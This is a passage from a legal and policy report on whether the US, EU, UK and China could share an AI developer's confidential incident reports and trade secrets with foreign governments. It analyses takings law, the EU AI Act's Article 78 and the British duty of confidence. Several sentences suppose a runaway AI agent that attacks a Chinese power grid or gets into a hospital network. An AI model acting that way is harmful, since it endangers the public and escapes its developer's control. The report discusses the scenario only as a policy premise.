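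Mahley argued that biological companies were harder to protect than chemical ones. A plant's overall capacity could reveal the size of its market and its likely profit, and its efficiency could come from an ordinary-looking arrangement of equipment. Inspectors might infer secrets even if the company covered its machines. Covering many of them might also make the company look as if it were hiding a weapons programme, and a competitor could encourage that suspicion.

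But Mahley's main objection was that the visits would not work. Chemical weapons ingredients are made in a limited number of recognizable factories, whereas almost any sizeable laboratory could switch to biological weapons work. The United States alone had thousands or perhaps tens of thousands of relevant sites. He said that even the most intrusive inspections physically possible would not produce useful, accurate or complete information. If he was right, better protection for trade secrets would not have saved the protocol.

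Mahley also gave reasons unrelated to companies. The United States had the largest declared programme for defending against biological weapons and feared that visits would expose its weaknesses. Some countries wanted to abolish existing export controls as part of the deal. He doubted that the draft met American constitutional requirements for ratification.

Trial inspections suggested that managed access might work in biology too. Several governments had tested inspection methods at chemical plants before they finished the chemical treaty. Britain then ran practice inspections at biological sites in the early 1990s and reported that hosts could generally protect commercial secrets. But these inspections used friendly teams, so they do not resolve Mahley's worry about hostile ones, and they cannot show that inspectors would catch a hidden weapons programme.

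Many governments disagreed with the American decision. According to *The US Statement at the Fifth Review Conference* (Pearson, Dando and Sims, 2002), statements on behalf of more than 50 of the roughly 55 negotiating states had supported using the draft as the basis for a final decision. James Leonard, a former American ambassador, told Congress that the protocol would improve American security despite its flaws. In *The BWC Protocol*, Ward (2004) argued that the talks would have failed anyway because some states wanted to weaken the convention.

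States disagreed even about whether company secrets needed protection. Iran wanted to delete the draft's references to commercial proprietary information. According to the Acronym Institute, when Mahley criticized this, Iran accused the United States of inconsistency because he had also insisted that the protocol was about disarmament and not trade.

In the same statement, Mahley said the United States supported the chemical treaty, which also exposes companies to foreign inspectors. So the American government was willing to accept some risk to company secrets when it expected inspections to find cheating.

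### What carries over to AI

Some researchers want to copy the chemical system for AI. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes audits of major data centres and challenge inspections at sites suspected of using more computing power than the rules allow. Much of the 1998 act could also work for AI. Congress could order agencies to share specified incident data, ban its release to the public, punish leaks and compensate the companies they harm.

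But a leak could do much more damage in AI. A competitor that steals a chemical process still has to build a plant, buy ingredients and train staff, while one that steals a model's weights needs only chips and can copy the weights perfectly at almost no cost. Compensation two years later would be a poor substitute for keeping the weights away from inspectors. Training methods are more like chemical processes, because an inspector could memorize a useful one and a competitor would still have to carry it out.

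A leak could also be harder to prove, because AI developers often arrive at similar training methods within months of each other. If a Chinese company started using Developer A's method soon after an alert, it might have stolen the method or invented it independently. Requiring the American government to disprove the theft could then be very expensive for taxpayers, but requiring Developer A to prove it could leave the company without compensation.

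OPCW inspectors' work is also easier because the question they must answer is fairly narrow and physical. They can test a sample for sarin without learning how the plant makes fertilizer. An inspector could similarly count the chips in a data centre without seeing any code. But no simple test will show China whether an AI agent attacked its power grid by accident. The evidence may consist of the agent's instructions and records of its behaviour, which could reveal how the developer trains and controls its models.

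The small number of frontier AI developers makes inspection easier, but it also makes it much harder to disguise whose data is in a report. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, suggests that international rules could focus on 5 to 10 of the world's biggest companies. Inspectors could visit them all, which was impossible for the biological sites that worried Mahley. But a report about "an American AI developer" leaves only a handful of candidates, whereas a national total for hundreds of chemical plants reveals little about any one of them.

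The US-China incident channel also has no equivalent of the OPCW. Its staff can remove sensitive details before other governments see a report, and they owe their duty of secrecy to the organization. But an intermediary would not necessarily remove such details. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a body that would give the United States and China all the information it received, though it also cites nuclear inspectors' duty to protect industrial secrets.

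If the US government sends Developer A's data directly to the Chinese government, Chinese officials will be the people most able to leak it. The 1998 act's rules on inspectors would not cover those officials, even if Congress copied the rules word for word into a new law. A statute for the incident channel would need to specify who pays if the receiving government leaks the data.

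## Would sharing a developer's secrets be a taking that requires compensation?

Congress gave companies a special compensation claim under the chemical weapons treaty, but it has passed nothing similar for AI. If the US government sent Developer A's training method to Beijing, Developer A would have to rely on the Fifth Amendment, which requires "just compensation" when the government takes private property for public use. It would have a good case if the government had explicitly promised to keep the method secret. Without such a promise it would probably lose, because under the main precedent the claim depends heavily on what the company could expect when it handed the secret over.

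### The *Monsanto* case

The U.S. Supreme Court set that precedent in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984). Companies must register a pesticide with the EPA before selling it in the United States, and must submit research on its safety. Monsanto, a chemical company, had spent more than $23.6 million on such research. A 1978 law let the EPA rely on one company's research when considering a competitor's application, and release much of the safety data to the public. Monsanto argued that the law took its property. A trial court agreed and ordered the EPA to stop.

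The Supreme Court held that a trade secret can be property if state law treats it that way, as Missouri's did. The owner of a trade secret can sell it or put it in a trust, much like land. The EPA argued that federal pesticide law overrode Missouri's property law. The Court rejected that argument because accepting it would let Congress turn private property into public property without paying.

To decide whether the EPA had taken the property, the Court used a test from *Penn Central* (1978), a dispute over building above a New York railway station. Judges weigh the character of the government's action, its economic impact, and how far it interferes with "reasonable investment-backed expectations", meaning what the owner could fairly count on when it invested. The Court found the expectations decisive. Since the law had changed twice, it divided Monsanto's data by the date of submission:

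| Date of submission | What the pesticide law provided | Would use or disclosure be a taking? |
|---|---|---|
| Before October 22, 1972 | Nothing on whether the EPA could use or disclose safety data | No |
| October 22, 1972 to September 30, 1978 | The EPA could not publish data that it agreed were trade secrets, or use them for a competitor without consent | Possibly |
| After September 30, 1978 | The EPA could publish most safety data, and could use data for competitors after a period of exclusive use | No |

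For the earliest data, Monsanto could cite the Trade Secrets Act, but the Court said that the Act "is not a guarantee of confidentiality". The Court reasoned that pesticides had long been a public concern, so Monsanto should have realized that the government might one day release the data.

After 1978, Monsanto knew the terms and submitted its data anyway, because it wanted to sell pesticides in the United States. The Court held that applying those terms was not a taking, as long as they were rationally related to a legitimate government interest. A company that valued its secrets more than the American market could sell only abroad.

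Only the law in force from 1972 to 1978 gave Monsanto an explicit guarantee. Even for that period, the company had to show that the data were trade secrets, that it had marked them as such, that the EPA's action conflicted with the guarantee, and that it had not received enough compensation through the pesticide law's arbitration system.

The Court held that using Monsanto's protected data to approve a competitor's product could be a taking, even if the government never published the data. A Chinese ministry that quietly passed Developer A's method to a Chinese developer would cause the same kind of harm. But the Court said in a footnote that a company cannot claim for sales it loses because the public learns that its product is dangerous. Developer A could therefore claim for the loss of its lead over competitors, but not for the embarrassment of a bad safety score.

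### Why Monsanto could get money but not an injunction

The Supreme Court lifted the order against the EPA. The Fifth Amendment allows the government to take property for public use if it pays compensation, and it can pay afterwards. The Tucker Act, a federal statute, already let owners sue the United States for compensation in what is now the Court of Federal Claims, so the trial court should not have blocked the EPA.

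Developer A would also struggle to argue that a transfer to Beijing was not for "public use". The Court said any conceivable public purpose is enough, and it accepted the aim of helping competitors enter the pesticide market, so preventing a military misunderstanding would easily qualify.

However, the rule against injunctions covers only takings that are "duly authorized by law". If no statute authorizes the transfer, Developer A can still ask a court to stop it under the Administrative Procedure Act, provided it finds out in time.

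### The tobacco companies' injunction

Companies have had more success stopping state governments. A 1996 Massachusetts law required tobacco companies to list the ingredients of each brand in order of quantity, and allowed the state to publish the lists if that "could reduce risks to public health". The companies had failed to copy one another's recipes by chemical analysis. Massachusetts did not dispute that publishing the lists would probably destroy the recipes' secrecy.

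In *Philip Morris Incorporated v. F Reilly* (Torruella 2002), a federal appeals court ruled for the tobacco companies. The law firm Holland & Knight (2004) noted that they won an injunction rather than money, and that the three judges each gave different reasons. The Tucker Act does not cover takings by states, so the Supreme Court's reason for refusing Monsanto an injunction did not apply directly.

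Judge Juan Torruella, who wrote the lead opinion, weighed the *Penn Central* factors. The tobacco companies had spent millions of dollars on recipes for brands that were sometimes worth billions. He distinguished *Monsanto* partly because the companies had not yet submitted anything, and Massachusetts was trying to force them to. In his view, a state could not remove a company's reasonable expectation of secrecy just by passing a law that required disclosure. Judge Bruce Selya voted for the same result but thought *Monsanto* already settled the case. Judge Kermit Lipez dissented.

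The companies had objected much less to confidential reporting. Texas required similar lists of ingredients but barred officials from publishing any that were trade secrets, and the companies complied and never challenged the law. That suggests they worried mainly about what would happen after they submitted the lists. But they had less to fear from Texas officials than Developer A would from Chinese ones.

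### Whether newer property cases change the rule

Two later Supreme Court decisions have given companies stronger arguments. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the government had tried to keep raisin prices stable by requiring growers to set aside part of their crop for the government, including 47% in one year. The Court held that physically taking goods is a "per se" taking, which requires compensation without any weighing of factors, just as taking land does. *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021) applied the same rule to a California regulation that let union organizers onto farms for up to three hours a day, 120 days a year. The regulation took away the farmers' right to keep people out, even though they kept their land.

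A developer's lawyer can easily extend this to secrets, because the Supreme Court said in *Monsanto* that the right to exclude others is central to a trade secret. If the government gives a secret to China, the developer can no longer exclude China. On this theory, the disclosure would be a taking even if the government had warned the company in advance or had a good reason.

Courts have not accepted the theory so far. The Ninth Circuit's *Pharm. Research & Mfrs. of Am. v. Stolfi* (2025) concerned an Oregon law that requires drug companies to explain price increases and lets the state publish their trade secrets if the public interest requires it. The companies argued that every such publication would be a per se taking because it would destroy all of the secret's economic value. The court disagreed for three reasons. *Monsanto* had used the flexible *Penn Central* test. The rule about property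 that loses all its value came from a case about land and might not apply to intangible property. The loss would also depend on which secret the state published and in how much detail. But the companies had not claimed that the taking was physical, so the court did not have to decide whether *Cedar Point* covers trade secrets.

*Horne* may help developers more by narrowing *Monsanto*. The government had argued that raisin growers, like pesticide companies, accepted the terms when they chose to sell. The Court rejected the comparison because selling produce is an ordinary use of property, while permission to sell a hazardous pesticide is a special government benefit.

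A government lawyer would say that a model capable of cyberattacks is more like a pesticide than a raisin. The dangers are reasonably comparable, but Monsanto also got a registration that let it sell its product in return for its data. The United States does not license frontier models, so a developer that reports an incident gets no permission in return. Under *Cedar Point*, the government can make health and safety inspections a condition of a licence, so a future licensing law would have a firmer basis than a duty to report alone.

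### xAI's challenge to California's training-data law

Elon Musk's company xAI has made these arguments against a California AI law, AB 2013. The law, in force since January 1, 2026, requires developers of generative AI to publish a "high-level summary" of their training data, covering 12 topics that include the data's sources and size and how the developer cleaned it. It makes no exception for trade secrets (Hattingh, 2026, *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency*). OpenAI and Anthropic published summaries. xAI sued California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, on December 29, 2025, and published a limited summary the next day.

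*Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) asked the court to suspend the law while the case continued. xAI relied on *Cedar Point* to argue that the law was a per se taking, and on *Monsanto* and *Philip Morris* to argue that it was also a taking under the *Penn Central* test. xAI had begun investing in its datasets in early 2023, a year before legislators introduced the bill, and said the law would mainly benefit its competitors.

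Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block California's AI training data law on March 4, 2026. He accepted that datasets and details about them could hypothetically be trade secrets, but he criticized xAI's "generalized, abstract pleading" (Nathan, Jameson and Hadzimehmodovic, *Trade Secrets 2026*, 2026). xAI had argued that the differences between companies' datasets were valuable. It had not alleged that its own datasets were unique or unusually large, or that it cleaned them in a distinctive way (PPC Land, *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law*, 2026). The judge therefore found the takings claim unlikely to succeed as xAI had written it. He also found that xAI had not shown it was likely to win on its free speech claim or its claim that the law was too vague.

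The ruling does not settle whether AB 2013 takes property, and xAI could return with more specific evidence. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the Ninth Circuit heard xAI's appeal on November 18, 2026, and had not published a decision by November 28. The law remains in force, and Judge Bernal has paused proceedings in his court until the appeal is over.

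Developer A would find it easier to be specific about its secrets, because its report describes one training method and the notes the intruder opened. It would still need to show a court, probably in sealed filings, that competitors did not know the method.

The Supreme Court could also change the law through the Oregon case. The drug companies have asked it to decide whether firms in "highly regulated" industries can ever reasonably expect their secrets to stay protected, according to SCOTUSblog's *PhRMA v. O'Day* (2026). *Justices Seek Solicitor General's Views On Drug Pricing Law* (Moreno, 2026) reports that on June 22, 2026, the justices asked the federal government whether they should take the case.

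### Publication and a confidential transfer

Massachusetts, Oregon and California all wanted to publish information, which ends its secrecy for good, while a confidential message to one government might not. In *Monsanto*, the Court wrote that owners lose their property right if they disclose a secret to people who are "under no obligation to protect the confidentiality of the information". The government could argue that the developer keeps its right if China has promised to protect the secret. But the Court also wrote that an owner loses its property interest once others receive the data or may use them, and it didn't mention how many others.

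Much therefore depends on whether China's promise counts as an obligation. The FDA's arrangements with European and British regulators are explicitly not legally binding, and an arrangement with China might not be either. If Chinese officials could break their promise without legal consequences, a court might treat the transfer more like an unprotected disclosure.

A confidential transfer is also harder to challenge because Developer A might never learn about it. The company would normally have six years to sue in the Court of Federal Claims. The court can delay the start of that period if the government concealed the transfer, but the company would still need evidence, and the government could try to withhold its diplomatic messages as state secrets.

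However, the government would have a better justification than California has. xAI can question whether consumers need to know how large a dataset is, but it would be harder to dispute that Chinese engineers need to know that an American company's AI agent is loose in their power grid. That would justify sharing the details they need to find the agent, though probably not the training method.

### Three versions of Developer A's report

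If the government sends all six fields of Developer A's report to Beijing, the company's rights depend on the terms under which it submitted the report.

| Terms of submission | Closest period in *Monsanto* | Could Developer A block the transfer? | Could it get compensation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A promise of secrecy | 1972 to 1978 | Yes, unless a statute authorizes the transfer | Probably, if it can prove a loss |
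| A law announcing that reports may go to foreign governments | After 1978 | Probably not | Probably not, though *Horne* gives it an argument |
| A law that does not mention foreign governments | Before 1972 | Yes, if it finds out in time | Probably not |

**A promise of secrecy.** The promise in *Monsanto* was in a statute. A written agreement with CAISI might also be enough if the official who signed it had authority to do so. Developer A could then also sue for breach of contract. Executive Order 14409 is a weaker basis because it states that it creates no enforceable rights. A law that only exempts reports from FOIA contains no promise about transfers to other governments.

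The government would have a strong position if a law had announced that it would share developers' secrets with foreign states. In *Monsanto*, the Supreme Court looked at when the company submitted its data, not at when it did the research, so the law could cover a method that Developer A had invented years earlier. Developer A would reply that it had no real choice because, unlike Monsanto, it was not applying for anything. Torruella's opinion also supports the view that a government cannot simply announce that it will stop respecting a property right. If a court accepted this reply, it would then have to weigh the company's loss against the need for the warning.

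Most existing channels rest on laws that do not mention foreign governments. In these cases, Developer A would probably get no compensation, because under *Monsanto* the Trade Secrets Act does not give it a reasonable expectation of secrecy. But the same Act could let Developer A block the transfer, because no law authorizes it.

Developer A could still try to argue that its secrets differ from the early pesticide data. The majority relied on the pesticide industry's long history of regulation, and frontier AI has a much shorter one. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor dissented, arguing that publicly disclosing even the pre-1972 pesticide data would have been a taking. Hattingh, writing about training data, sees AI's short regulatory history differently, arguing that because AI regulation was only beginning when xAI made its investments, the company could not reasonably have assumed that disclosure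 rules would never follow.

### How a court would price the loss

Just compensation is normally the market value of the property on the day the government takes it. Courts base it on the owner's loss rather than the recipient's gain. In *Brown v. Legal Foundation of Washington* (2003), the Supreme Court held that a state owed nothing for the interest it took from certain clients' accounts, because the clients could not have earned any net interest themselves. Similarly, if Developer A's secret stayed safe in Beijing, a court could decide that the government took the secret but owes the developer nothing.

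Trade secrets rarely have a market price, so judges would probably calculate compensation using methods from lawsuits between companies. They can estimate the owner's lost profits, or the fee a willing buyer would have paid for a licence. If someone has destroyed the secret completely, they can try to value the whole secret, sometimes starting from what it cost to develop.

For example, suppose the training method reduces the cost of a $500 million training run by 10%, and competitors would otherwise discover it within a year. A Chinese developer that planned one such run in that year would save $50 million. It might have agreed to split the saving and pay $25 million for a licence, so a leak to that company could be valued at roughly $25 million.

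A claim for the transfer alone would be worth less. If a buyer thought there was a 20% chance that Chinese officials would pass the method on, it might pay $5 million less for the secret (20% of $25 million). Developer A could claim that reduction even if no leak had happened, but it would need evidence for every number.

The licence fee may also be too low. Developer A might have refused to sell to a direct competitor at any ordinary price, because the competitor could use the savings to win A's customers. The estimate for model weights could reach billions of dollars.

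### If the foreign government leaks the secret

The US government would probably argue that it is not responsible for what Chinese officials do. In *National Board of YMCA v. United States* (1969), rioters in the Panama Canal Zone damaged buildings while American troops were using them. The Supreme Court refused compensation because the government's involvement in the damage was not "direct and substantial" enough. In *Langenegger v. United States* (1985), a federal appeals court rejected a claim over a coffee plantation that El Salvador had expropriated. The owners said the United States had pressed El Salvador to carry out land reform, but the court held that diplomatic persuasion did not make the United States liable.

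Developer A's case would be stronger than either, because the US government itself would have handed over the property. The company would also have to show that the leak was a foreseeable result of the transfer. It could cite US agencies' suspicion that Beijing knew about Chinese firms' distillation campaigns. The government would reply that China had promised confidentiality and broken that promise. A court might accept that reply, so Developer A should claim that the transfer itself was a taking and use the leak as evidence of how much the company lost.

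The company could also sue the US government for negligence or another civil wrong under the Federal Tort Claims Act. In *Jerome Stevens Pharmaceuticals v. FDA* (2005), the D.C. Circuit let a drug company pursue such a claim after the FDA posted the company's trade secrets on a public website. But the Act excludes claims arising in a foreign country, which the Supreme Court has interpreted to mean claims for injuries suffered abroad. If a Chinese competitor used the method in China, Developer A and the government would have to argue about whether the company suffered its loss there or at home.

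### The scholarly dispute

Legal scholars disagree about whether *Monsanto* gives companies too little protection or too much. In *The Constitutional Protection of Trade Secrets under the Takings Clause* (2004), Richard Epstein, a defender of strong property rights, argued for more protection. He would treat the forced disclosure of a secret much like the seizure of a physical object. He mainly objects to the Court's treatment of the data Monsanto submitted after 1978. If a warning is enough to avoid compensation, he argues, the government can take any secret by announcing its plans and then making disclosure a condition of doing business.

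Amy Kapczynski uses history to answer this kind of argument in *The Public History of Trade Secrets* (2022). In the early twentieth century, courts often upheld laws that made companies reveal what was in their products. The Supreme Court wrote in 1919 that manufacturers' right to secrecy was subject to the state's power to require a fair description of their goods. In Kapczynski's account, trade secret law developed mainly to stop employees and competitors from breaking confidences, and companies have only recently used it to resist regulation.

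Defenders of property rights can answer that the 1919 case did not require companies to reveal everything. Torruella made this point in the tobacco case, saying that "fair information" about a product may be much less than its full recipe.

Christopher Morten's *Publicizing Corporate Secrets* (2023) proposes a compromise in which agencies could give companies' secrets to selected recipients, such as researchers, who agree not to use them to compete. This would reduce the harm to companies while letting outsiders check what regulators and companies are doing. A confidential incident alert is similar, but the approach works only if the conditions can be enforced. An American agency can punish a researcher at an American university who breaks the rules, but if a Chinese ministry broke them, the agency could do little except stop sharing.

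Kapczynski's and Morten's arguments also support sharing trade secrets with foreign governments less strongly than they support publishing them. Kapczynski and Morten want disclosure because it helps the public hold companies and regulators to account. Sharing the secrets confidentially with Beijing would not do that, although it might keep Americans safer.

The two sides agree most when the government has promised secrecy. Epstein would protect the information as property, and those who see trade secrets as a matter of trust can cite Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes, who wrote in 1917 that "the property may be denied, but the confidence cannot be." They disagree most about a law that announces foreign sharing in advance. Under Epstein's approach, the government would still have to pay for the secrets it sends, whereas under *Monsanto* it probably would not have to.

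## What do European, British and Chinese laws and trade agreements allow?

EU law lets officials give a developer's confidential information to foreign regulators, under a clause that American AI law lacks. The clause applies only where a confidentiality arrangement guarantees adequate protection, and the EU does not appear to have one for AI with China or the United States. British law has no such clause, but officials could share a developer's information with its consent, or possibly without it if giving a warning mattered more than keeping the secret.

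Chinese officials mainly need their own government's approval to share trade secrets, so China could share its companies' secrets more easily than the United States could. Trade agreements would rarely stop any of these governments from passing a secret to another government.

| | European Union | United Kingdom | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds developers' secrets | AI Office | AI Security Institute | Cyberspace Administration and other regulators |
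| How it gets them | Legal powers | Voluntary access | Legal powers |
| Main secrecy rule | Article 78 of the AI Act | Duty of confidence | Bans on leaking or illegally providing secrets |
| Route to a foreign government | Confidentiality arrangement with a foreign regulator | Consent or public interest | Official approval |
| Could the company object first? | Probably, if it knew | Yes, if it knew | Very unlikely |

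### What the EU's AI Office can demand

The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises companies that offer general-purpose AI models in the EU, including American companies. Developers must publish a summary of their training data, but most of what they tell the office stays confidential. The EU AI Act requires a technical file that includes the computing power used to train the model, the training time and the known or estimated energy use. Once Developer A offered A-5 in Europe, the file would cover the model's compute figure, training method and test results.

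The Commission's online guide to the Act describes two powers to obtain more information. Under Article 91, the Commission can demand the file and any other information it needs to check compliance. Under Article 92, the office can evaluate a model itself if that information is insufficient or if it needs to investigate a serious risk at EU level. The Commission can demand access to the source code for these evaluations.

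In July 2026, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) specified that this access may include the model's weights, the computers that host it, and everything the developer's own employees can reach. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logs of what the evaluators do. The AI Office can therefore compel access that CAISI gets only by agreement.

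The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, 2026, three weeks after its enforcement powers took effect, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Commissioner Henna Virkkunen told Euractiv that the requests concerned cybersecurity, safety and copyright (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). Developers of the most capable models must also report serious incidents. Euractiv has reported that OpenAI notified the EU of the Hugging Face hack under the Act, so European officials already hold information about an American company's incident.

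### When Article 78 lets the EU share secrets abroad

The EU AI Act's *Article 78* requires everyone who applies the Act to protect trade secrets, confidential business information and source code. Officials may request only data that is "strictly necessary" to assess risks and use their powers, and must delete it when they no longer need it. These rules have applied since August 2, 2025, under *Article 113*.

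Article 78(5) of the AI Act lets the Commission and EU member states exchange confidential information with "regulatory authorities of third countries", meaning countries outside the EU. It does not require the company's consent. The EU's 2017 medical devices law has similar wording, but the AI Act adds that the exchange must be necessary and the information adequately protected.

| Condition in paragraph 5 | China | United States |
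|---|---|---|
| The exchange is necessary | Plausible for the date and kind of an incident, but not for a training method | The same |
| It complies with international and trade agreements | No obvious obstacle to a basic warning | The same |
| The recipient is a regulatory authority | The Cyberspace Administration probably is; the foreign ministry probably is not | The FTC is; CAISI is doubtful |
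| A confidentiality arrangement exists | None published for AI | None published for AI |
| It guarantees adequate confidentiality | Difficult to show | Easier to show, but not certain |

The condition that the recipient be a "regulatory authority" could cause trouble in an emergency. The Cyberspace Administration of China regulates generative AI, but military commanders or diplomats might decide how to respond to an apparent attack. On the American side, CAISI has the most relevant expertise, but it cannot order a developer to do anything, so a lawyer would have to argue that it still counts as a regulatory authority.

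Article 78 does not define "adequate". EU data-protection law uses a similar phrase, and in 2015 the EU's Court of Justice interpreted it as protection "essentially equivalent" to the EU's own. The court struck down two successive arrangements for sending personal data to the United States, in 2015 and 2020, largely because of American surveillance laws. It might be less strict about company secrets, since the protection of personal data is a separate fundamental right in the EU.

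If the court applied the same standard, the United States could cite the criminal penalties in the Trade Secrets Act. China also punishes officials who leak secrets. But its National Intelligence Law requires organizations and citizens to support state intelligence work, and Chinese regulators answer to a government that wants Chinese developers to catch up. A written promise from the Chinese government would probably not be enough to "guarantee" confidentiality.

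The EU already cooperates with many countries on AI. *How the EU cooperates its way into the global AI race* (Blablová, Němečková and colleagues, 2026) maps its partnerships with twelve of them, which range from computing infrastructure to agreements between governments. But an agreement to cooperate does not satisfy paragraph 5 unless it also protects confidential information. The EU's arrangement with Singapore, for example, is for exchanging expertise and supporting good practice in testing, which officials can do without revealing any company's secrets (Singapore's Ministry of Digital Development and Information, *Singapore and the European Union Agree to Strengthen Collaboration on AI Safety*).

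An arrangement with China would have some precedent. Since 2006, the European Commission has exchanged information with Chinese regulators about dangerous consumer goods, such as toys that could choke a child. The alerts mostly concern goods made in China, so they help Chinese officials find the factory responsible. They seldom contain secrets that European manufacturers would want to keep from Chinese competitors.

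### Whether the EU could send a warning without an arrangement

Under paragraph 4 of Article 78, the secrecy rules do not affect officials' rights or obligations regarding "the dissemination of warnings, including in the context of cross-border cooperation". A Commission lawyer could argue that this lets officials send Beijing an urgent warning even without a confidentiality arrangement.

The argument has two weaknesses. Paragraph 4 preserves rights that officials already have, so the lawyer would still need to find a right to warn China in another law. The phrase "cross-border" may also refer only to borders within the EU. *Recital 167*, which explains the Act's secrecy rules, refers to cooperation between authorities "on Union and national level" and does not mention foreign governments. A court would probably conclude that anyone who wants to send secrets outside the EU must use paragraph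 5. A warning containing no confidential information would need neither paragraph.

### EU officials' treaty duty of secrecy

Article 339 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union forbids EU officials from disclosing information covered by professional secrecy, even after they leave their jobs. It specifically mentions information about companies, their business relations and their costs. The treaty ranks above the AI Act, so a court would have to interpret paragraph 5 consistently with the treaty.

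The main precedent is *AKZO Chemie v Commission* (1986). The Commission was investigating AKZO, a Dutch chemical company, and gave some of AKZO's documents to the small British competitor that had complained. The Court of Justice held that a complainant must never receive another company's business secrets, and that the Commission must give the company a chance to go to court before handing over disputed documents.

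The Commission could argue that a transfer under paragraph 5 is different, because no law had allowed it to give business secrets to AKZO's competitor. But Developer A could still claim the same chance to object. If a court agreed, the Commission would have to give the company more warning than American law guarantees.

EU courts can also order EU institutions to pay damages for breaches of confidence. In the 1970s, Stanley Adams, a manager at the Swiss drug company Hoffmann-La Roche, secretly gave the Commission evidence of its anti-competitive practices. Commission officials later let the company see documents that helped it identify Adams, and the Swiss authorities arrested him. In 1985, the Court of Justice ordered the Commission to pay only half of his losses because he was partly to blame for his exposure. Developer A could bring a similar claim over an unlawful transfer, but it would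 have to prove that the breach was sufficiently serious and caused it actual loss.

### The Trade Secrets Directive

The EU's 2016 Trade Secrets Directive requires member states to let companies sue over the unlawful acquisition, use or disclosure of their secrets. It would add little protection against a transfer that meets the conditions of Article 78 of the AI Act, because it treats a disclosure as lawful if EU or national law requires or allows it. It also leaves in place the rules under which public authorities disclose information that companies have given them.

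Article 78 also refers to the directive's exceptions, one of which covers disclosures that protect "a legitimate interest recognised by Union or national law". Public safety is clearly such an interest, so an official might rely on this exception to warn a foreign government that had no confidentiality arrangement with the EU. But a court would probably limit it to necessary and proportionate disclosures, because the conditions in paragraph 5 would have almost no effect if it covered every useful warning. An example would be giving the Chinese authorities the few technical details they needed to stop an AI agent already inside a hospital's network.

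### The 2026 amendments

The EU revised the AI Act in 2026 through a law called the Digital Omnibus on AI. The final text (Council of the EU, 2026) delays several of the Act's requirements but leaves Article 78 unchanged.

The omnibus adds a limit that could indirectly restrict foreign sharing. It gives the AI Office more power over AI systems, such as chatbots, that a developer builds on its own general-purpose model, but information the office collects under the new Article 75a "shall be used only for the purpose of this Regulation". The AI Act's purposes include protecting health and safety, so a warning about a runaway agent would probably qualify, though a message meant only to reassure the Chinese military might not. The limit does not cover information about the underlying models, which the Commission obtains under Articles 91 and 92.

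### Whether Article 78 protects companies too much

Some critics think the Act already gives companies too much secrecy. In *Secrecy Without Oversight*, Gauci, a lawyer in Malta, argues that regulators must meet a high standard to see information, while companies can claim a trade secret with little evidence. A regulator might then have to go to court to see what it needs. Gauci proposes giving companies 30 days to justify such claims and letting experts examine sensitive algorithms in secure facilities.

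Gauci supports the argument with *CK v Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a 2025 case about a company that refused to explain how it had assessed a person's credit. The Court of Justice held that a company cannot refuse to explain simply by claiming trade secrecy. A regulator or court must weigh the secret against the person's right to an explanation.

Parts of the criticism are hard to reconcile with the Act. Gauci attributes to Article 78 the words that confidentiality "must not prevent or hinder effective enforcement", but they do not appear in the enacted article, though it does list the effective implementation of the Act among the interests that officials must protect. Article 78 also mainly governs what officials do with information once they have it. Articles 91 and 92 require developers of general-purpose models to hand it over and contain no exception for trade secrets.

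The July 2026 rules address another part of the criticism. In proceedings that could lead to a fine, the European Commission can set a deadline for a company to justify each claim of secrecy and supply a redacted version. If the company misses it, the Commission can treat the information as not confidential. The Commission can also disclose a genuine secret if there is an "overriding interest", but it must first give the company a week to object. Gauci's concern remains stronger for the national authorities that supervise other AI systems, because these rules do not apply to them.

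The dispute is about what regulators can see, and giving them more access would not make it easier to share secrets with foreign governments. If the AI Office collected more secrets, it would have more to protect, and developers would have more reason to oppose an arrangement with China.

### The United Kingdom's duty of confidence

The UK AI Security Institute is a government body that tests frontier models. Developers give it access voluntarily, and no statute specifically governs what it may do with their information. *Looking ahead* (2025), a report on how the institute and the EU's AI Office could work together, notes that the institute handles companies' proprietary information, whereas the AI Office is a regulator. It adds that confidentiality sometimes requires the two to work separately.

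The UK has no general equivalent of the US Trade Secrets Act. British ministers can also conduct foreign relations without specific authority from Parliament, as long as they do not break the law. A government lawyer would therefore look mainly for a rule that forbids the transfer.

The most likely basis for a claim is the duty of confidence, which judges developed over many years. In *Coco v Clark* (1969), a dispute over the design of a moped engine, the High Court said a claimant must normally prove that the information was confidential, that the recipient received it in circumstances that created a duty to keep it confidential, and that the recipient used or disclosed it without permission. Developer A's training method would easily meet the first two conditions if the company had given it to the institute for testing. The testing agreement could make the duty stricter, or allow some kinds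 of sharing.

The duty applied even to disclosures made in private. In an off-the-record briefing in 2012, a senior British tax official told two journalists about a film investment promoter's tax affairs. In 2016, in a case brought by Ingenious Media, the Supreme Court ruled that this was unlawful, even though the official had not expected the journalists to publish what he said. The government had argued that the briefing would help the tax authority do its work, but the judges refused to read the authority's power to disclose information so broadly.

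British law allows a person to break a confidence when the public interest in disclosure outweighs the public interest in confidentiality. In *W v Egdell* (1990), lawyers for a man held in a secure hospital after killing five people commissioned a psychiatrist's report to support his release. The psychiatrist found that the man was still dangerous and sent the report to the hospital without the man's consent. The Court of Appeal approved the disclosure, although Lord Justice Bingham wrote that the psychiatrist could not have sold the report to a newspaper.

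The same reasoning could justify a limited warning to a rival state. If an AI agent from a British laboratory had broken into a Chinese power company's network, the institute could tell the Chinese authorities what to look for. It would have to warn a body that could act on the information and disclose only what that body needed, so it could seldom include a training method. No British court appears to have applied the defence to a government that gave a company's secret to a rival state.

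Section 2 of Britain's National Security Act 2023 makes it a crime, punishable by up to 14 years in prison, to disclose a trade secret without authorization on behalf of a foreign power or with intent to benefit one. An official who shared a developer's secret to help China protect its power grid would arguably intend to benefit China. The government could reply that a minister had authorized the disclosure, but a company might argue that only the secret's owner could authorize it, so a cautious official would ask the developer first.

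### British information law and agreements with allies

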